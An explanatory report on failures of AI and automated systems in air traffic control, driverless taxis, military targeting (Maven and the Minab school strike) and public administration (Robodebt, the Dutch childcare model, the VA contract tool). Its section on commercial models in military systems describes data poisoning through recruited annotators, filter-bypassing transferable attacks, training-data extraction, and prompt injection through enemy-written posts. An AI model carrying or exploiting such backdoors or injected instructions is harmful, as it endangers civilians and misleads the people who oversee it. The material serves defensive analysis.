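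Lawmakers also objected that frontline workers had reportedly learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not judge its effect on controllers, as WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reported. The union's statement means that the FAA introduced the tool without formal input from the organisation whose members know best which routes cause trouble in storms, though it does not show that SMART is unsafe.

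*Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, by Shepardson, reports that Duffy replied to critics by calling SMART essentially "dumb AI" and saying that controllers stay in charge. Some of the criticism seems misdirected. House Democrats worried that SMART might hallucinate safety-critical information, a fault usually associated with language models, but the FAA describes SMART as predictive AI, which is more likely to fail by making a wrong forecast. Still, Duffy's reply does not address the request for test results, and there is little experience elsewhere to draw on. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told the Associated Press that no other country has a working tool of this kind.

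### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

In January 2023, the United States issued a nationwide ground stop, an order that holds departing aircraft on the ground, after contract workers accidentally deleted files from a system that warns pilots of hazards. The only other nationwide ground stop in 25 years followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The failure of November 2026 began with a router, a device that directs traffic between parts of a network. The defence contractor L3Harris, which operates the network that carries the FAA's radar data and radio calls, was replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. On 21 October one of its technicians tried and failed to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He came back on Friday 13 November and again had difficulty. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*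 reports the preliminary explanation that FAA administrator Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. According to that explanation, the main fibre line had a fault that the technician did not know about, and this kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread into the network over a backup copper line.

The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, enough to overwhelm its older equipment. It named a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, as a second possible source, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. L3Harris had installed a similar router there some weeks earlier. Duffy later told senators that the contractor had set up the Arkansas router so that messages circulated repeatedly. This can happen when a network contains a loop. A router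 passes on a message, receives it back by another path and sends it out again, so traffic grows without any new messages.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, instability appeared at 17 of the 22 en route centres and several approach facilities. According to Funk's *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026), controllers reported that radar and radio signals came and went, at times on both their primary and backup lines. The FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54 p.m., according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026), and lifted it at 8:15 p.m. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began. Controllers guided them to safe landings using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that kept working throughout.

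Finding the source took hours. L3Harris then blocked traffic from the two sites, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Cisco, which made the network's older routers, said in an analysis that L3Harris was slow to detect the instability and that this prolonged the disruption, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

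The tracking company FlightAware recorded 9,132 cancellations for the day, while another count gives about 12,462. Both counts include cancellations that the ground stop did not cause. Over three days, the total passed 18,000 and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

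Many people suspected SMART because it had gone national that week. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled it out the same evening and pointed to ageing equipment. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, the agency's reason is that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That alone does not rule out an indirect effect. Better evidence against SMART's involvement is that engineers traced the flood to particular routers, and that every party to the later dispute, including those with most to gain from blaming someone else, has argued about routers, wiring and supervision.

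The FAA also found no evidence of a cyberattack. The network is not connected to the internet, so an attacker would need someone inside an FAA facility, according to Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*. This isolation did not protect the network from an authorised contractor who was trying to improve it.

### New routers on an old network

The companies and officials disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre, and says it has asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper division made the new router, says the device worked as the contractor had configured it and that it has received no such request. Cisco says the two types can work together if they are integrated properly. Duffy calls the failure the vendor's error,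 but he conceded that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better, and on 2 December he asked his department's inspector general to investigate both, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

A new router may work exactly as its manual describes and still send more messages than a much older router can handle. Testing each device separately would not reveal the problem, because it occurs only when the two are connected. A network that is being upgraded contains many combinations of old and new equipment, some of which nobody has run before, and the FAA's upgrade will take years.

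L3Harris points out that it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. However, it had told lawmakers that only 69 of the 400 upgraded routers it had installed were operating. Even if all 69 had run without trouble, the usual statistical rule would let an engineer be 95% confident only that fewer than about 4% of such routers would cause a failure. In the full programme of more than 3,600 routers, 4% is about 150, and one bad router in the wrong place was enough to stop the country's departures.

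The copper backup line was meant to protect the site if the first line broke, but on 13 November it carried the flood into the rest of the network. Backups help only if they do not share the fault, and the FAA has had trouble with them before. During a five-hour ground stop at Dallas's two main airports in September 2025, the agency said that L3Harris had failed to make sure its redundant links worked, as CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reported. On the day SMART launched, a railway construction crew in New Jersey accidentally cut a fibre line, and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. A mistake in rail had disrupted telecommunications and, through it, aviation. Bedford said at the launch that the FAA has only one backup when a fibre line is cut, and nothing if that backup fails too.

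The ground stop is useful for judging SMART only because it shows the conditions the tool works in: old equipment, new equipment that few people have seen running alongside the old, and a contractor that may need hours to find a fault. SMART had no part in the outage, so the outage cannot show whether its forecasts are good or how often managers will wrongly trust them. Adding SMART to all 22 centres in the same week as the router work also made the cause harder to see from outside. If the fault had been subtler, engineers would have had two recent changes to investigate instead of one.

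### How a planning tool could fail in the same setting

SMART depends on its data arriving on time. If each of its 200 streams were up to date 99.9% of the time and the streams failed independently, the chance that all of them were up to date at a given moment would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. At least one would be stale almost a fifth of the time, so the tool must routinely cope with missing data. A feed that keeps repeating its last value is more dangerous than one that goes blank, because the screen looks normal and the fault is harder to notice.

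If the weather feed is half an hour old, a thunderstorm moving at 30 miles an hour has travelled 15 miles since the last update, and SMART could recommend a gap between two storms that has already closed. The FAA's big rectangles waste airspace, but they tolerate this kind of error better than a narrow corridor does. A pilot with weather radar would probably still see the storm and ask to turn, so a controller would likely face a dozen unplanned requests at once rather than an accident. On a day like 13 November, many feeds could go stale together because they may share lines, and the 82% would then be far too optimistic.

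Someone could also falsify a feed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2026 that the FAA had gaps in how it handled jamming and spoofing, which means transmitting fake signals. Fake signals for planes that do not exist could make a region look full, and SMART would then send real traffic elsewhere.

A wrong forecast does more damage when the whole country uses it. If planners at 22 equally busy centres independently misjudge their capacity by about 10%, some too high and some too low, their errors partly cancel, and the error in the national total is typically about 2% (10% divided by the square root of 22). If all 22 rely on one model that is 10% too optimistic, the errors don't cancel, and the national total is also 10% too high. On a busy day, this common-cause failure would put too many flights in the air everywhere,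 with no quiet region to take the excess.

Local managers can refuse a bad recommendation, but they may have no reason to, because each sees mainly their own region, where a few extra flights look reasonable. The specialists in Washington, the command centre and the airlines would all use the same forecast. The FAA regards this as one of SMART's advantages, and it should prevent many needless conflicts. But it also removes some of the disagreements that used to help people discover wrong figures.

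The third danger is losing the tool after staff have come to rely on it. Suppose a piece of airspace can safely take 40 aircraft at a time. Planners without SMART schedule 34, because their forecasts are rough, and planners with SMART schedule 39. If SMART fails at noon, the afternoon's flights already have their departure times, so planners have a margin of one aircraft but are back to rough forecasts that require a margin of six. They can hold planes on the ground, which is safe but expensive, but they must still find room for aircraft already in the air.

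The Washington trial involved fewer than four reroutes a day, so the FAA could have switched SMART off with little effect. An outage would do more harm as the tool becomes more useful and planners get out of practice at working without it. The FAA is also thousands of certified controllers short, so it will be tempted to use any time SMART saves to cover gaps in the rota. On 24 November lawmakers asked what would keep air traffic control running if SMART had an outage, and requested an answer within six days, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA said it would reply to them directly. A good answer would include a written plan that staff have already practised.

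### Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout

AI helped a failure spread in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when Waymo's driverless taxis added to the traffic jams. Waymo attributed the problem to its own precaution of having some cars request confirmation from remote staff before crossing an intersection with a dead signal. Few cars normally send these requests at the same time, but the blackout led cars all over the city to send them at once.

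This kind of queue grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 75 arrive. The backlog grows by 15 a minute, so after 20 minutes 300 cars are waiting. A car that sends a request then will wait five minutes for an answer, possibly in the middle of a junction. The same staff would have kept up with 55 requests a minute, so a test with a small fleet, or with one broken signal, would not have revealed the problem.

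Human drivers also slow down at junctions where the traffic lights are out, but each decides for themselves when to go. Waymo's cars shared a limited number of remote staff and, as Axios pointed out at the time, depended on mobile phone networks that the blackout also disrupted. A lost connection and overloaded staff have much the same effect on the street, where the car stands still and the drivers behind it cannot tell why.

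City officials put more emphasis on clearing the roads. They urged residents to stay off them so that emergency crews could move, and Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. It acknowledged that its delays had contributed to congestion but said the streets were already overwhelmed. Neither the city's account nor Waymo's measures how much of the congestion the taxis caused, and with signals out across much of the city, there would have been serious jams without them.

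Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks the company had added for safety. The cars would then depend on accurate outage information, including at the edge of a blackout, where one junction has power and the next does not.

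## Defence: AI-assisted targeting and the strike on a school in Minab

Military target lists can also rest on records written years earlier, and the buildings they describe may have changed use since then. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. A US intelligence database still listed the school as a military site. US forces had used an AI-enabled system called Maven to help plan the day's strikes. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and the public evidence does not establish how much the AI contributed.

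### How Maven turns data into a proposed target

When Project Maven began in 2017, US intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for signs of a threat, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the Pentagon's chief AI officer submitted to Congress. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, the software that people now usually mean by "Maven". The system had more than 50,000 users by May 2026.

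*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public explanation. Together with *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the system's development, it suggests the following sequence.

1. Drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and intelligence documents feed data into the system. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024.
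2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and video for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts confirm or correct the labels.
3. Maven shows the results on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.
4. A user selects a target. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or other weapons within reach, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
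5. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. The user orders the strike in the same software, watches the effect through drone or satellite images, and records the damage.

A fixed site such as a naval base can also become a target because it is in a database, even if no camera spotted it that day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how US staff prepare such targets. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, plus a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders for individual units. Maven shortens at least some of these stages.

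US policy requires people to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot (cited in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Maven is therefore advisory AI, although a user can go from a recommendation to an order without leaving the screen.

Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of its role differ. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The documents that might show which account is right are not public. CSIS relied partly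 on unpublished Palantir papers, and Probasco left out operational details because the military still uses the system.

Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy. But even a correct identification can lead to a terrible mistake, because the software can detect a vehicle without identifying the people inside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria during which Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that military staff had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

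### The arithmetic of a thousand targets

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. Breaking Defense reported that they had hit 13,000 after 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

Officials present this speed as Maven's main achievement. In army exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped a unit could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions not to strike.

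The 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran averaged one every 86 seconds. If one person spent 30 minutes checking each target, the full list would take 500 hours of work. Finishing it in 24 hours would require about 21 reviewers working without a break, or 63 on eight-hour shifts. A two-hour check, long enough to look through old satellite images, would require 84 reviewers without breaks, or 250 on shifts.

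However, 86 seconds was the pace of the strikes, not necessarily the time anyone had for a review. Planners selected opening-day targets before the war began. If they had spread the same 500 hours over four days, six people working around the clock could have done the work. The number of reviewers and the time they spent on each target are unknown. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, believes they had too little time. He told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

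Reviewers' success also depends on what they look at. Suppose 1% of the records behind 1,000 targets are wrong, which makes ten bad targets. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten errors would miss one, and at the same rate would miss 13 among 13,000 targets. This assumes the reviewer checks each record against another source, such as a recent photograph. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all rely on the same wrong database entry, all three will approve the target without catching the error. The same problem occurs in control rooms when two models use data from one broken sensor.

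### What happened at Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that at least 123 children died, and Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168 dead.

The school building had once been inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and a naval installation still stood less than 100 yards away. A wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. A commercially available satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

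A Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times gives the most detailed account of how the school became a target. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and described a series of small failures. According to them, an out-of-date entry classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They said staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

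One US analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 and written remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. O'Connor notes that press reports blame "ignored warnings", among other things. This warning, however, may never have reached anyone who could have acted on it.

The officials also said some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. The White House had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and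 it might not have caught the mistake.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not include. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software can do the kind of check the CENTCOM staff expected, but it does not show that Palantir had agreed to provide it in February.

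It is unclear whether Claude played any part in the strike. CSIS cites press reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven during the war on Iran, but this does not show that anyone used it for the school site. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that Maven can work without, so the site could have become a target without it.

Former military officials interviewed by Semafor blamed humans, not AI, because people had maintained the outdated data in Maven. Defense One puts more weight on speed and argues that Maven let staff produce targets faster than they could verify them. Both explanations could be true, since the database error came first and the rush may have removed a chance to catch it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* adds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack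 the school.

Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether a slower process would have spared the school. Staff working by hand might have looked at a recent image and seen the playground, or they might have trusted the same entry. To answer this, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed about the site, who opened which images, and how long each person spent on them.

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported on 13 July that members of Congress wanted the results. CNN found that month that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months, but it was still unreleased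 on 26 November. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September, and President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame.

In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes. Its criticism concerns the attacker's duty to verify targets, which applies regardless of the software used.

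### Experiments on human approval

The officials who said CENTCOM staff trusted Maven too much were describing automation bias, which few researchers have measured in soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

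Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was sometimes wrong, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues found that when the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were also more sensitive to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when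 told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way.

These results suggest that training helps, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways, and their task was easier to get right than a commander's. They formed their own opinion before seeing any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target list starts with the recommendation. The experiment also tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, which is the mistake the officials describe at CENTCOM.

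Doctors have taken part in more of these studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance in pathology, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. There were few biased decisions, so the experiment could have missed an effect on frequency. It also used a countdown to create time pressure, while real pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases, which is closer to the situation of someone working through a list of 1,000 targets.

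An AI system could also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians choosing treatments. Inaccurate AI predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy to 50%, significantly below that of clinicians working alone. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy was 55%, but the two estimates are imprecise and their ranges overlap widely. Withholding predictions also increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there. A targeting system that withholds predictions about doubtful sites could have a similar drawback if staff assume that a site with no prediction has passed.

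The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable opinion of AI. At Minab, approving the target presumably took much less effort than correcting the record, which would have meant finding a note in a separate system.

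The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Studies with specialists doing realistic tasks found much less of it or none, which is a reason to doubt that officers approve whatever Maven proposes. However, an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with tools that were consistently accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. Staff may therefore become less likely to catch a tool's remaining errors as it improves.

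### Commercial models as a way into military systems

No published account of the Minab strike describes an attack on Maven, but *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial AI makes military systems easier to attack. The paper is about foundation models such as Claude, which companies train on enormous collections of text and images and sell for many uses.

They argue first that foundation models lack the traceability that armed forces normally require for critical equipment, meaning a record of where every part came from and who worked on it. The training data includes web pages that anyone can edit, which allows data poisoning. Large numbers of workers also write or score training examples, and an adversary who recruited some of them could have them reward bad answers on a chosen subject. The resulting model might behave well in every test but fail on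 that subject.

The military could train the model further on its own data and add safety filters, but Khlaaf and colleagues say that attackers can bypass both. They cite research in which attacks developed on one model also worked on others. An adversary could therefore develop an attack on a commercial model and then use it against the military version. Outsiders can also extract some of a model's training data by studying its answers, which is a risk if the data includes military secrets or citizens' personal details. The US Navy's chief information officer had already advised against using commercial models in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

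Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that military AI may need to be separate from commercial models. They accept that a purely military model would still make mistakes and could still leak data. It would also be expensive, and a company with hundreds of millions of users may find flaws that a small classified project would miss.

*Mind the Gap* draws on attacks against other models and did not test Maven. It appeared in October 2024, a month before Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. An Iranian hacker cannot simply open Maven and type instructions to Claude, but may be able to influence it indirectly. According to Defense One, Maven combines classified data with open sources. These might include social media posts about where enemy forces are, which the enemy can write. A false post could mislead a human analyst too, but a language model might also be vulnerable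 to prompt injection, and it can read far more posts than any analyst.

Commercial computing can also be attacked physically. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. The Pentagon has told its suppliers to remove Claude because of a contract dispute with Anthropic, but the problem will remain if another company's general-purpose model replaces it.

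The case for using AI anyway is that people make many mistakes without it. Probasco describes the older targeting process as manual and full of opportunities for error, from collecting data to matching targets with munitions. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If Maven reversed those proportions, they would have much more time to check whether a site was still a military base. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

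Shabibi examined US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's early models in December 2017, and found no evidence that the models reduced harm to civilians. Recorded harm increased, but the number of strikes that used the models is classified, so the increase may have had other causes. The software has also changed a great deal since then.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on preventing civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing military work can produce the same errors faster. He said armed forces rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. One such feature could compare the date of each target's record with the latest satellite images and hold back any site that had changed. For the school in Minab, years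 of images would have been available.

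## Public administration: automated judgements about people and contracts

Civilian agencies also act on records, and a wrong entry can leave someone without income. Benefits, tax, permits and procurement count as infrastructure because millions of people depend on them and the decisions carry legal force. The British Department for Work and Pensions makes about 2.5 million payments worth £1.3 billion every working day, according to a Czech news report, Volný's *Hackeři s pomocí AI ochromili britské úřady. Vláda neví, kdy obnoví služby*. On 26 November 2026 the department detected suspicious activity and disconnected some of its services from the internet. It said pensions and regular benefits would still go out, but people could not go online to make a new claim or report a change in income, and 1,400 extra staff had to answer telephones.

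A system that runs smoothly but gives wrong answers is harder to notice than an outage, and it can continue for years because the letters still go out on time. Meanwhile, each decision to stop a payment, refuse a permit or demand money back stands until someone overturns it.

### Robodebt and the averaging error

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-known case. It used simple automation, not machine learning, and the faulty step was basic division.

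Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients reported these earnings themselves. To find people who had reported too little, the government used a system that compared their reports with the annual income on their tax returns. The system spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights, a method known as income averaging. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains.

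Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing in the next 13 while on benefits. Averaging the A$26,000 total over all 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each. For simplicity, suppose also that the benefit is A$560 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 (working) | Next 13 (on benefits) |
|---|---:|---:|
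| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$560 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | A$0 | A$560 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | – | A$110 |
| False overpayment | – | A$450 |

The person received exactly the right amount. Averaging nevertheless produces a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850.

Checking the figures against the tax return would not expose the mistake, because the averaged earnings add up to the correct annual total. Averaging works for someone who earns the same wage all year. An expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry points out in The Conversation that many benefit recipients do not, including people without standard full-time hours and students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. People often claim benefits because their income has just changed, so the government used the method on the people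 for whom it was least reliable.

The government had only an estimate, but recipients had to prove it was mistaken. They could do so with payslips, if they still had them. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so in 2016 a person might have needed records from a job they left more than five years earlier.

Estimates of Robodebt's damage vary. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Some of them never paid, and The New Daily (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was wrongfully recovered from 381,000 people. The government that later set up the inquiry counts more than 500,000 victims (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020.

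The inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in July 2023. According to its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable" method became government policy, but she wrote in her preface (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023) that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Witnesses described officials ignoring serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices also gave evidence.

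Many of those who appealed won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous first-level tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging while the scheme remained in place. Each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept calculating everyone else's the same way. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government persisted with it for almost three more years.

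### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

A Robodebt recipient who saw the calculation could work out what was wrong with it. This was harder for Dutch parents, because the tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose whose childcare benefit to investigate, and parents did not know their scores.

From 2013, the model used patterns in earlier claims to estimate how likely each claim was to be wrong. Officials then examined the highest-scoring claims by hand and made the decisions, but the model had already marked these families as suspicious. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why a score was high.

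One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

Even without such a factor, a model that learns from past investigations can reproduce investigators' choices about which claims to check. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 claims, of which 50 contain errors. Officials check 800 claims in the first neighbourhood and 200 in the second, and find 40 errors and 10. If unchecked claims count as correct in the training data, the first neighbourhood looks four times as risky, although the true error rates are identical. Officials who follow the model then check more claims there and find more errors.

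High scores were most harmful when combined with harsh rules. The authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Appeals seldom helped, because the highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. The model's share of the harm is hard to determine, because investigators also targeted whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency.

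### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025, President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 hospitals and pays benefits to former members of the armed forces, had 76,000 by its own count. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined on 17 March to help with the review. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting organisation then run by Elon Musk, and finished the first version of an AI tool on his second day.

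ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the tool's code and results. The tool had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them.

The tool used an LLM in two passes. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value from the opening 10,000 characters of a contract, then judged from the same text whether the contract was "munchable". It was instructed to spare work that directly supported patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves. ProPublica examined the prompts and found that they did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain which services a hospital needs to function. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. Other models from the same supplier could take in more than 50 times as much text.

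The first pass wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. At that value, the contracts would have cost $37 billion in total. The repeated figure should have been a warning, and the correct values were available in a public database.

The errors in the second pass were harder to spot because each came with a plausible reason. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as several steps removed from patient care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had marked every field for that contract "not found", and the reason it gave was that nothing showed a link to essential medical work. Missing information counted against the contract, much as missing payslips counted against people in Robodebt.

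The prompt also contained corrections for mistakes in earlier versions. ProPublica found that all of them dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. The revisions therefore probably made the tool flag more contracts without making it more accurate. ProPublica's examples show what kinds of mistakes the tool made, but not what share of the 2,000 flags was wrong.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to run his code and act on its output. He said that he passed the list to VA employees, who corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended without human review. A VA spokesman called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed decisions several times.

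It is unclear how thorough those reviews were. VA employees told ProPublica that in earlier rounds of cuts they sometimes had little time to defend a contract, in one case a few hours. An internal email sent before Lavingia's tool existed limited the justification to 255 characters, or about two sentences. ProPublica does not show that the limit still applied afterwards. If it did, a reviewer who knew why ceiling lifts matter could have said so, but could not have explained much else.

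The VA had announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia arrived, so GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, may overstate the tool's part when it describes AI as having had a prominent role in choosing some 600 cancelled contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that were on the tool's list and that the VA later cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This does not prove that the VA cancelled them because of the list. Lavingia writes in *DOGE Days* that DOGE had no direct authority and that agency heads made the real decisions.

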